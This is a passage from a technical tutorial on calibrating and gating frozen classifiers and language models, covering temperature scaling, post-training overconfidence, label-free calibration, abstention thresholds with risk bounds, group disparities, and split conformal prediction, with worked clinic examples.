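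| Matrix scaling | K² + K | yes | true classes; 5,000 were too few for K = 100 |
| Input-dependent temperature | about 90 in Tomani and colleagues' network | no | true classes; 5,000 to 12,500 in their tests |

### When scaling changes the ranking

People often say that temperature scaling cannot affect AUROC because it is a monotone transformation. A strictly increasing map of one score does preserve AUROC, and Platt scaling with a positive a is such a map. Isotonic regression can change AUROC a little, since its flat steps create ties. With three or more classes, temperature scaling is not a map of one score at all. If the predicted class leads rival j by Δⱼ logits, its confidence is

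1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ/T)),

a form that Rabanser and Papernot also use. With two classes the sum has one term, so a bigger lead always means higher confidence. With more classes, the number of rivals matters too.

Suppose that on input A, the predicted class's logit is 4 higher than the runner-up's, and the other classes are negligible. On input B, the predicted class's logit is 8 higher than the logit of each of ten other classes.

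| Temperature | Confidence on A | Confidence on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.997 |
| 1.74 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.425 |

At T = 4, B's lead over each rival is still twice A's, but B's ten rivals together now have more probability than its predicted class. A wrapper that withholds the less confident answer would withhold A's before scaling and B's after it. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images whose order changes one way at T = 0.3 and another at T = 3. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) had already used this reordering to explain why temperature scaling can make answer sets smaller.

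Rabanser and Papernot expect reordering to affect very few inputs in practice. Larger effects are possible at extreme temperatures. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), AUROC averaged 0.841 over ten training runs at T = 1 and 0.789 at T of about 15. That temperature would turn the clinic's 0.93 into 0.30, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary fitted values. A builder can check the effect by computing AUROC before and after scaling. If the signal is a language model's "Yes" or "No" about its own answer, there are only two classes, so a single T cannot change the ranking.

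### Why post-training makes language models overconfident

Language models tend to lose calibration during post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant. Xie and colleagues attribute this to what each stage optimises. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) minimise log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, whereas reinforcement learning maximises reward.

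Suppose that for one kind of message, influenza is the right answer 70% of the time and a cold is right 30% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the model gives influenza a probability of 0.7. If the model is instead trained with a reward of 1 for each right answer, and it answers "influenza" with probability p, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. The reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty about an answer that is wrong 30% of the time.

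Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. It minimises

−log σ(β log[r(y_w)/r(y_l)]),

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other one, β is a constant and r is an answer's current probability divided by its probability in the starting model. The loss depends only on how far the two answers have moved relative to each other. Nothing in it ties an answer's probability to how often that answer is right.

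A comparison of successive versions of one model supports part of this account. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports ECE on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, for three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. ECE was 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after a further stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, so nearly all of the increase came from DPO. The 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning also shows that minimising log loss on one body of text doesn't guarantee calibration on new questions.

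Xie and colleagues started with a Qwen3 4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it further in three ways. All three used the same data, which covered their seven test tasks.

| Further training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 0.806 | 78.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034 | 0.879 | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.135 | 0.809 | 80.6% |
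| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 | 81.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly restored calibration on these tasks. The experiment is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning causes the problem, since further reinforcement learning slightly reduced ECE. Xie and colleagues attribute the reduction to accuracy rising closer to the model's confidence, which stayed equally high. Not every post-trained model is badly calibrated, since GLM-4 9B had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on their four classification tasks.

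Extreme confidence values also make a threshold hard to use. In another of their tests, a system looked up documents whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. When the threshold was raised from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions with a look-up rose only from 25% to 31% for the original model, but rose from 2% to 84% for the fine-tuned one.

### Fitting a temperature without labels

When labels for a new task are scarce, several methods can choose a temperature without them. *Thermometer* (2024) learns from other, labelled tasks to predict a new task's temperature from its unlabelled inputs. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard fine-tuning dataset to learn to predict a temperature for every token. The paper reports that this improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

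Another approach uses the pretrained model as a reference, because it is often better calibrated than the assistant built from it. DACA, a 2025 method from Luo, Wang and colleagues, runs both models on unlabelled questions and picks the T that brings the assistant's probabilities closest to the reference model's in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This amounts to minimising log loss with the reference model's probabilities in place of true labels. If the assistant's logits are (4, 2, 1) and the reference model gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best T is 2.05, the same value obtained from ten labelled examples in those proportions.

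The approach goes wrong when the two models choose different answers. The reference model's confidence then concerns its own answer and says little about whether the assistant's is right. Disagreements can also push T very high. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, give the exact condition. For one question, with reference probabilities p_k, the best T is finite only if

Σ p_k z_k > the plain average of the logits.

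For logits (4, 2, 1) the plain average is 2.33. A reference model that gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 produces a sum of 2.1, so the fit keeps improving as T grows without limit. With 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 the sum is 2.5 and the best T is about 9.5. (The DACA paper states that T is infinite whenever the reference model gives the assistant's choice less than 1/K. That is correct for two options, but this last case is a counterexample for three.)

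DACA avoids the problem by fitting T only on questions where both models give the same answer. It also works when the reference comes from a different model family. With Gemma 3 12B as the reference, it reduced the ECE of the API-only GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0% on MedMCQA. The paper also reports higher accuracy among answers above a fixed confidence threshold. This doesn't necessarily mean the scores rank answers better, because lowering an overconfident model's scores leaves fewer answers above the threshold.

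Dropping the disagreements discards a lot of data. Across the models Luo, Lin and colleagues examined, the median disagreement rate was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. When they put disagreements back at full weight, calibration was best with roughly half of them included. SupportCal therefore keeps every disagreement but weights it. To get the weight, it divides the reference model's probability for the assistant's answer by the reference model's probability for its own top answer, then multiplies the result by the average of the same ratio across other pretrained models. If the ratio is 0.5 for the reference model and averages 0.6 for the others, the question counts 0.3 times as much as an agreement.

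DiCal, first released as Dual-Align, uses the models' intermediate layers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, converted each layer's hidden state into probabilities over the answer options and compared the two models layer by layer. When the models agreed on the answer, they stayed close throughout, and the assistant was just more confident at the end. When they disagreed, the gap jumped at one intermediate layer. From that layer on, DiCal measures how evenly the score of the predicted answer is spread over the layers. It then chooses one T to match both the final probabilities and this spread, giving the spread more weight when the jump is large. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was 10.3% with only the final probabilities matched, 6.1% with only the spread matched, and 2.9% with both. Fitting T requires access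 to the hidden states of both models, but using it does not.

The table gives ECE in per cent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

| Model and task | Uncalibrated | DACA | Later label-free method | Temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU, one T per subject | 23.7 | 8.6 | – | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 (DiCal) | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | 23.8 | 16.8 | 5.2 (DiCal) | 5.2 |
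| Average of 12 models, MedMCQA | 31.9 | 6.7 | 5.1 (SupportCal) | – |
| Average of 7 models, MathQA | 26.4 | 7.8 | 5.7 (SupportCal) | – |

DACA beat labelled fitting in the first row, where each subject had only a small labelled set. With enough labels from the same task, a builder has little reason to use a reference model, since all these methods estimate the same single number, the temperature. A simpler label-free method can also do better on some models. Averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the answer options gave an ECE of 1.8% for Llama 3 8B on MathQA, against 6.1% for SupportCal, but averaging takes several calls per question.

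Other label-free methods replace the assistant's confidence instead of rescaling it. In one version of *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the confidence is the average probability that the pretrained model assigns to the assistant's answer. Both models then score the same answer, but each question needs an extra call. *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation* needs no pretrained reference. It measures agreement among repeated samples on unlabelled questions and trains a small predictor to estimate that agreement from one answer. The predictor will presumably also learn to assign high confidence to mistakes that the model makes every time.

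### Changing the model instead

A builder who can train the model has other options, such as the supervised fine-tuning that Xie and colleagues used, although the result is no longer the same frozen predictor. For open-ended tasks, they trained the model on its own correct answers, which preserved its way of reasoning. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 92.5% before training, 94.6% after training on these answers, and 83.1% after training on the dataset's original solutions.

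Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, argue that a fitted temperature is too specific to the dataset it was fitted on. Their method, CALM, nests one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem trains the model's weights to minimise log loss, after adjusting the logits with a multiplier and an offset for each token in the vocabulary. The outer problem chooses those adjustments to make predictions on held-out inputs less concentrated. The inner problem guards against the model treating all answers as equally likely, which would be the result of spreading out the predictions alone.

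The table gives the ECE of CALM and temperature scaling on multiple-choice questions. Each method was trained or fitted on either general instruction data (Alpaca) or matching multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Uncalibrated | Temperature, general data | CALM, general data | Temperature, matching data | CALM, matching data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
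| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

With data that matched the test questions, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM on all four models. With general data, CALM did better on three, and the fitted temperature left two models worse calibrated than no correction. CALM improved calibration most on Mistral, but accuracy there fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. For Llama, accuracy on the test questions fell by 2.4 percentage points, and average accuracy on five other benchmarks fell by 5.8. Results for these two models also varied more between training runs. Temperature scaling doesn't reduce accuracy, so a builder who can label a sample of the questions the system will receive should try it first.

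## Setting the threshold for answering or abstaining

A builder can calculate the confidence threshold for abstaining using costs, a limit on errors, or the number of cases staff have time to review.

### From costs to a threshold

The clinic's threshold of 0.9 follows from its costs of 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for an abstention. With costs of c_w and c_a instead, releasing an answer that is right with probability p has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, which is no more than c_a when

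p ≥ 1 − c_a/c_w.

The formula is known as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published on the reject option in 1957 and 1970. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. If an abstention cost the clinic 8 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.2. The clinic should then answer every message, because the most likely of four causes always has a probability of at least 0.25.

If the signal isn't calibrated, the builder can instead pick the threshold with the lowest total cost on the calibration set. Chow's rule also treats all errors alike. If mistaking influenza for a cold is worse than the reverse, the builder must calculate the expected cost of each possible answer and compare the lowest with c_a, the cost of abstaining.

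It is often hard to say how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Its method lets the user set a limit on selective risk, the error rate among released answers, and looks for the threshold at which the predictor answers the most inputs within that limit. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank whose staff can review only a limited number of loan applications, so the bank fixes the answer rate and tries to minimize selective risk.

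The builder can set a target answer rate without labels. To answer 80% of inputs, the builder sets the threshold at the 20th percentile of the confidence scores in the calibration set. With 1,000 examples, by Hoeffding's inequality, the true answer rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

### The risk–answer-rate curve

Plotting selective risk against answer rate shows what each threshold would achieve. To draw the curve, a builder sorts the calibration answers from most to least confident, releases them one at a time and recalculates the error rate after each. The table shows the results for ten new messages, seven of which the model got right. The bars trace the curve, with one block for every 2.5 percentage points of risk, and the last column gives the total cost at the clinic's prices.

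| Answers released | Last one released | Answer rate | Selective risk | Curve | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0% | | 9 |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0% | | 8 |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0% | | 7 |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 25% | ■■■■■■■■■■ | 16 |
| 5 | right | 50% | 20% | ■■■■■■■■ | 15 |
| 6 | right | 60% | 17% | ■■■■■■■ | 14 |
| 7 | right | 70% | 14% | ■■■■■■ | 13 |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 25% | ■■■■■■■■■■ | 22 |
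| 9 | right | 90% | 22% | ■■■■■■■■■ | 21 |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 30% | ■■■■■■■■■■■■ | 30 |

A stricter threshold can raise the selective risk. Going from seven answers to four raises it from 14% to 25%, because this removes three right answers and keeps a wrong answer that has high confidence. Under the clinic's penalties, releasing three answers gives the lowest total penalty. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 3 instead of 10, releasing seven would give the lowest total, 6.

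The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Here it is the average of the ten selective risks, 0.153. A random order would average 0.30, and a perfect order, with all seven right answers ahead of the three wrong ones, would score 0.065. The difference between the actual and perfect areas, 0.088, is due to imperfect ranking. For a model with accuracy a, Rabanser and Papernot define the perfect curve as having a selective risk of 0 when the answer rate c is at most a, and 1 − a/c otherwise.

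The area weights confident errors most heavily. The mistake in fourth place contributes 0.110 of the 0.153, while the one in last place contributes 0.010. A newer variant, AUGRC, divides the errors by all inputs instead of by the released answers, so the same two mistakes contribute 0.07 and 0.01. Both areas average over thresholds that nobody intends to use, so a builder who has a target answer rate should compare signals at that rate.

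### A bound on selective risk

A curve drawn from a calibration set is only an estimate. Suppose the clinic fixes its threshold before looking at any calibration labels, 300 messages pass it, and all 300 answers are right. If the true selective risk were b, the chance of no errors would be (1 − b)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when b is 0.0099. The 95% upper bound on the selective risk is therefore about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives nearly the same figure.) One error would raise the bound to 1.6%. Only answered messages count, so a system that answers 30% of messages needs about 1,000 labelled messages to get 300.

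With e errors among n accepted answers, the upper bound is the b that solves

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to e,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers from n, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Statisticians call it the Clopper–Pearson bound.

The calculation no longer holds if the clinic tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best record, since that record may be luck. With ten thresholds and a 5% chance of failure for each, the chance that at least one bound fails could be as high as 50%. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this in a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR):

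1. Choose a target risk r* and a failure probability δ, and sort the m calibration examples by confidence.
2. Let k be log₂ m, rounded up. For 1,000 examples, k is 10.
3. Use the confidence of the middle example as the threshold. Count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and calculate the bound with δ/k in place of δ.
4. If the bound is below r*, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining examples. Otherwise try a higher one.
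5. After k steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

For 1,000 examples and a total δ of 5%, each step gets a δ of 0.5%. At that level, 300 answers without an error give an error bound of 1.75%, and a bound of 1% takes 528 error-free answers instead of the 299 needed at a δ of 5%. The builder has to check the returned bound, because it can be above the target if the signal ranks answers badly.

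The proof applies the binomial bound at each step as if the threshold were fixed, but the search used the same labels to choose that threshold. Listing the thresholds in advance avoids this problem. *Learn then Test* (2021) treats the choice as a series of hypothesis tests, where the p-value is the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed if the selective risk were exactly at the limit. For 300 error-free answers and a limit of 1%, the p-value is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The builder can divide δ among the listed thresholds, or test them in a fixed order at the full δ and stop at the first failure.

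Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on image classifiers, using top-class probability as the signal and a δ of 0.001. The table gives some of their results on separate test images.

| Images and network | Target risk | Selective risk on test images | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.5% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.9% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 9.4% | 60% |
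| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10% | 9.9% | 65% |

The share of inputs a gate must reject to guarantee a given error rate depends heavily on the base model. The CIFAR-10 network was wrong on only 6.5% of images before any abstention, so it could meet a 2% error target and still answer most of them. Researchers still use the procedure. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

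Very strict targets are harder to meet. Pugnana and colleagues ran SGR with many kinds of confidence signal on 44 image and tabular datasets. Their strictest target was a tenth of the error rate of always guessing the most common class. The best methods averaged about a third of the permitted error, but the worst averaged almost three times the permitted error. Small calibration sets may partly explain the misses. With 1,000 examples and a δ of 0.001, certifying a 1% risk requires 917 accepted answers with no errors. SGR returns a threshold even when none qualifies. The guarantee also applies only to new inputs from the same distribution as the calibration set.

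### What freezing the model costs

A frozen model with an abstention threshold was still trained to answer every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, argue that a network should do better if it learns to predict and abstain together. They compare such a network to a student who may choose five of ten exam questions and so studies only the five easiest topics.

SelectiveNet has a shared body and three output heads. The prediction head f gives the answer, the selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether to release it, and an auxiliary head h predicts the answer for every input. Training minimises

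α [R(f, g) + λ max(0, c − φ)²] + (1 − α) R(h),

where R(f, g) is the prediction loss weighted by g, φ is the average of g, c is the target answer rate and R(h) is the auxiliary head's loss on all inputs. The squared term penalises the network for answering too little. Without the auxiliary head, the network would concentrate on part of the training set before it had learned useful features, and would tend to overfit to the wrong part. The experiments used α = 0.5 and λ = 32, with a separate network for each target rate.

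On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 2.43% at a 90% answer rate, compared with 2.89% for a threshold on an ordinary network's top-class probability. At a 70% answer rate, the risks were 0.32% and 0.42%. The largest relative reduction was on photographs of cats and dogs, from 0.68% to 0.35% at an 80% answer rate. On house numbers, the two methods had the same risk at a 95% answer rate. Joint training still required held-out data to reach the intended answer rate. A network trained to answer 75% of CIFAR-10 images answered 80% of the test images until Geifman and El-Yaniv reset its threshold on unlabelled examples.

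The advantage did not hold in a broader comparison. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on their 44 datasets at seven answer rates. A plain threshold on top-class probability had the lowest error rates on average, whether applied to one network or to the average of several. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the leading methods at one or more answer rates. Most differences between methods were not statistically significant, so a builder who can't train a selector jointly with the predictor probably loses little.

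Freezing the predictor rules out training several networks and averaging them, the method that ranked first at every answer rate. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap between a real curve and the perfect one by a sum of errors due to ambiguous labels, the model's own limitations, bad ranking, small samples, and imperfect training or distribution shift. A wrapper can improve the ranking by using a better signal, and more calibration data reduces the sampling error, but a wrapper can't make up for a weak base model. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, larger networks came closer to the perfect curve than a small one.

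The choice of signal can matter as much as joint training. In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) trained models to predict a number and an interval meant to contain the true value. Interval width, a natural signal for abstaining, helped identify large errors in the predicted number (AUROC 0.72), but it did worse than chance at identifying intervals that missed the true value (AUROC 0.38). Ranking the same model's predictions by a learned gate instead of by width gave better results on all 18 tabular datasets and closed a median of 87% of the gap to a perfect selector. Rubi and Katz trained the gate and the model together, so the test doesn't show that a gate added to a frozen model would do as well.

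### How one threshold treats different groups

A threshold that lowers the overall error rate can raise it for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which models rely on a misleading cue. In a set of chest X-rays, for example, many patients with fluid around the lung already had a chest tube, and a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. The paper defines each group by its correct label and whether the cue is present.

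Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy for the worst group fell. On three other datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but by different amounts. When the model answered only half the inputs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

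Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the confidence when an answer is right and the negative of the confidence when it is wrong. A threshold of τ withholds every answer whose margin lies between −τ and τ. Suppose two groups' margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on +1 and the other on −0.25.

| | Group centred on +1 | Group centred on −0.25 |
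|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 84% | 40% |
| Answer rate at τ = 1 | 52% | 33% |
| Accuracy at τ = 1 | 96% | 32% |

In the group centred on −0.25, most of the confident answers are wrong, so abstaining on the doubtful ones removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The paper proves that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including this one, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts at 50% or more and lowers it otherwise.

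Gaps between groups can also widen even when every group improves. The paper compares each model with a reference that releases the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them without regard to group. On the worst groups, the models did considerably worse than this reference.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues tested training the model to minimise its loss on the worst group, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. Accuracy without abstention became more similar across groups, and abstaining then improved accuracy on the worst group in all five datasets. The method needs group labels during training, and it cannot be used on a frozen model because it changes the weights.

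Abstentions can also fall unevenly across classes. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on seven two-class datasets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of cases. At an answer rate of 70%, 11 of the methods cut that class's share among answered cases to less than half of its usual level. SelectiveNet cut it to 0.375 of that level. PLUGINAUC, which fits its rule on held-out data, kept the share at 1.05 times the usual level. It abstains on cases whose score for the rarer class falls between two bounds, and aims to rank the two classes well instead of minimising errors. Pugnana and colleagues warn that if a system mostly refers bad loan applicants to staff, the staff may start to treat a referral as a sign of a bad applicant.

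Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured uneven abstention in three frozen vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. They used Waterbirds, which shows water and land birds against matching or mismatched backgrounds, and NICO++, which shows 60 kinds of object in six settings. For each model, they used unlabelled images to set a single threshold that would let it answer about 80% of inputs. They then measured how far the answer rate for the least-answered group fell below the overall rate.

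The gaps on Waterbirds were 13 to 22 percentage points when the signal was the difference between the two highest class scores. Using the highest score alone reduced them to between 4 and 6 points. The table shows the effect of this switch in percentage points.

| Images | Model | Answer-rate gap | Error in the worst group | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | OpenAI CLIP | −9.1 | −2.0 | +2.3 |
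| Waterbirds | LAION CLIP | −17.9 | −0.3 | +1.9 |
| Waterbirds | SigLIP | −9.4 | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| NICO++ | OpenAI CLIP | +0.3 | +5.4 | +4.3 |
| NICO++ | LAION CLIP | −2.6 | +6.6 | +4.1 |
| NICO++ | SigLIP | −4.3 | +6.6 | +3.9 |

The changes in worst-group error on Waterbirds could be due to chance, but those on NICO++ are clear. A signal that spreads abstentions more evenly on one image dataset can therefore be a bad choice for another.

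Part of the cause on Waterbirds is that the score difference also reflects whether the bird matches the background. Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds. Switching between land and water changed the score difference 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. The pasting may have introduced artefacts, though.

Sahoo and colleagues also prove that answer rates are equal at every threshold only if the signal is statistically independent of the group. This independence is difficult to combine with good ranking when the model is less accurate on one group, because a useful signal tends to be lower there. Adding random noise to a signal also evens out the answer rates, but it causes more errors. They therefore recommend checking whether a replacement signal does better than the original with noise added. The highest score passed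 this test on Waterbirds but failed it for OpenAI CLIP on NICO++. They also recommend reporting answer rates and error rates together for each group, since a group's error rate can look low simply because the system answered few of its cases. Their groups were backgrounds and settings, so a system that makes decisions about people would need its own audit.

If the builder knows each input's group, they can set a separate threshold for each group, but each then needs its own calibration data. Showing with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is at most 1% takes at least 299 accepted answers from that group, even if none is wrong. In a group like the one centred on −0.25, raising the threshold only lowers accuracy, so the system should withhold all of that group's answers.

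## Returning answer sets with a coverage guarantee

When the clinic withholds a diagnosis, it also discards the model's partial information, for example that the cause is almost certainly influenza or a cold. A wrapper can keep that information by returning a set of answers. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, builds such sets. Most practitioners use a version called split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration examples separate from the model's training data.

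### Choosing which answers go in the set

The method needs a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is higher the worse answer y fits input x. For a classifier, a simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to y. The builder also chooses a target miss rate α. If α is 0.1, the target coverage is 90%, meaning that the set should contain the true answer with probability 0.9.

1. Run the frozen predictor on the n calibration examples and compute the score of each example's true answer.
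2. Sort the scores and find the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
3. For a new input x, return every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose the clinic uses 99 calibration messages and an α of 0.1. Then k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.88, each set contains every cause with a probability of at least 0.12.

| Influenza | Cold | Allergy | Something else | Set |
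|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | {influenza} |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 | {influenza, cold} |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | all four causes |

The last two messages have the same top-cause probability, but only one of the sets narrows the diagnosis. If the model were more accurate, q might be 0.4, and a message whose top cause had a probability of 0.50 would get an empty set. Builders can avoid this by always including the top cause, which cannot lower coverage.

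With too few calibration examples, k is larger than n and the set has to include every possible answer. Avoiding this takes at least 9 examples for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage.

The procedure also works for numerical predictions. If the score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, the set is the interval f(x) ± q.

### Why the true answer is in the set nine times in ten

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) prove the guarantee with a counting argument, roughly as follows, in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Adding the score of a new message's true cause to the 99 calibration scores makes 100 scores. If the messages are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true cause when the new score is no higher than q, the 90th smallest of the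 other 99. That happens exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest of the 100, so the probability is 90/100.

In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which gives

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Ties between scores can push the probability above the upper limit but not below the lower one.

The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are uncalibrated, but it requires the builder to fix the score without using the calibration set. If the clinic fitted a temperature on the same 99 messages, those messages' scores would benefit from the fit and the new message's score would not, so the clinic should fit the temperature on other messages. The guarantee also fails if new messages are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

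The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new messages. A clinic that drew 99 unusually easy messages would get a low q and answer sets that omit the correct answer too often. With continuous scores and independent examples, the long-run coverage of one fitted wrapper follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 99 messages this is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. About 6% of calibration sets would give coverage below 85%. With 1,000 messages, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider sufficient for most purposes, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01.

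A builder with a small calibration set can use a higher rank to reduce the risk of low coverage. If the clinic used the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, average coverage would be 95% and the chance of long-run coverage below 90% would be about 2.5%, but the answer sets would be larger.

### Average coverage and coverage for one patient

Users often want a stronger promise than the one conformal prediction makes. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, for example by 10 to 15 mmHg. If the intervals have 95% coverage, 95% of such statements are right across all patients. They might still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage among older patients is high enough to make up for it. Statisticians call the average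 over all patients marginal coverage. Conditional coverage would require

P(the set contains the true answer | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for (almost) every input x.

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can achieve conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, a method with conditional coverage for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability on its own. Such inputs are typical when features vary continuously, so no calibration patient has exactly the new patient's measurements. Patients with similar measurements help only if their outcomes are also similar, and without that assumption, outcomes could jump suddenly at the new patient's values.

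Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that coverage hold in every group containing at least a share δ of the population. An easy way to meet it is to lower the overall miss rate to αδ, because a group of size δ or more with a miss rate above α would by itself push the overall miss rate above αδ. To get 95% coverage in every group of at least 10% of patients, the builder would use 99.5% intervals. These are 43% wider than 95% intervals if errors follow a bell curve, and the difference is greater if large errors are more common. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without further assumptions.

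The result concerns all groups of a given size, including arbitrary ones. The builder can instead choose a few groups in advance, such as age bands, and run split conformal prediction separately within each. The rank argument then applies to each group, though with 99 calibration examples per group, coverage still has a standard deviation of 0.03.

Coverage can also vary with the size of the set. Suppose 60% of the clinic's sets contain one cause and are right 85% of the time, and the other 40% contain several causes and are right 97.5% of the time. Average coverage is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.975 = 0.90, which meets the 90% guarantee. But a nurse who acts only on the single-cause sets will be wrong 15% of the time. Answering only when the set has one member therefore does not guarantee a selective risk of 10%.

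Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking coverage by group and by set size, and reporting the lowest figure in each case. They also describe a score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely answer down to y, which tends to make coverage more even. The simpler score gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often.

### Valid sets from a poor model

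A bad model gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its sets are larger. Suppose a fault replaces all the clinic's scores with random numbers. About 90% of random scores fall at or below q, so each of the four causes has about a 90% chance of being in any set. The average set contains about 3.6 of the four causes. With 1,000 classes, it would contain about 900. A wrapper that ignored the message and returned all four causes 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise would also have 90% coverage.

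Confident errors have a similar effect. Suppose that on 12 of the 99 calibration messages, the model gives the true cause a probability below 0.01. The 90th smallest score is then above 0.99, so the sets include causes with very low predicted probabilities. The set for the message with probabilities 0.93, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 now contains all four causes. The wrapper has corrected for the overconfidence, but it can't identify which messages the model gets wrong, so every set grows.

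A reported coverage of 90% is evidence that the procedure works as intended, but not that the model is good. To compare two models or two scores, a builder should compare the sizes of their sets at the same coverage and check whether the larger sets go to the harder inputs.

### Conformal risk control

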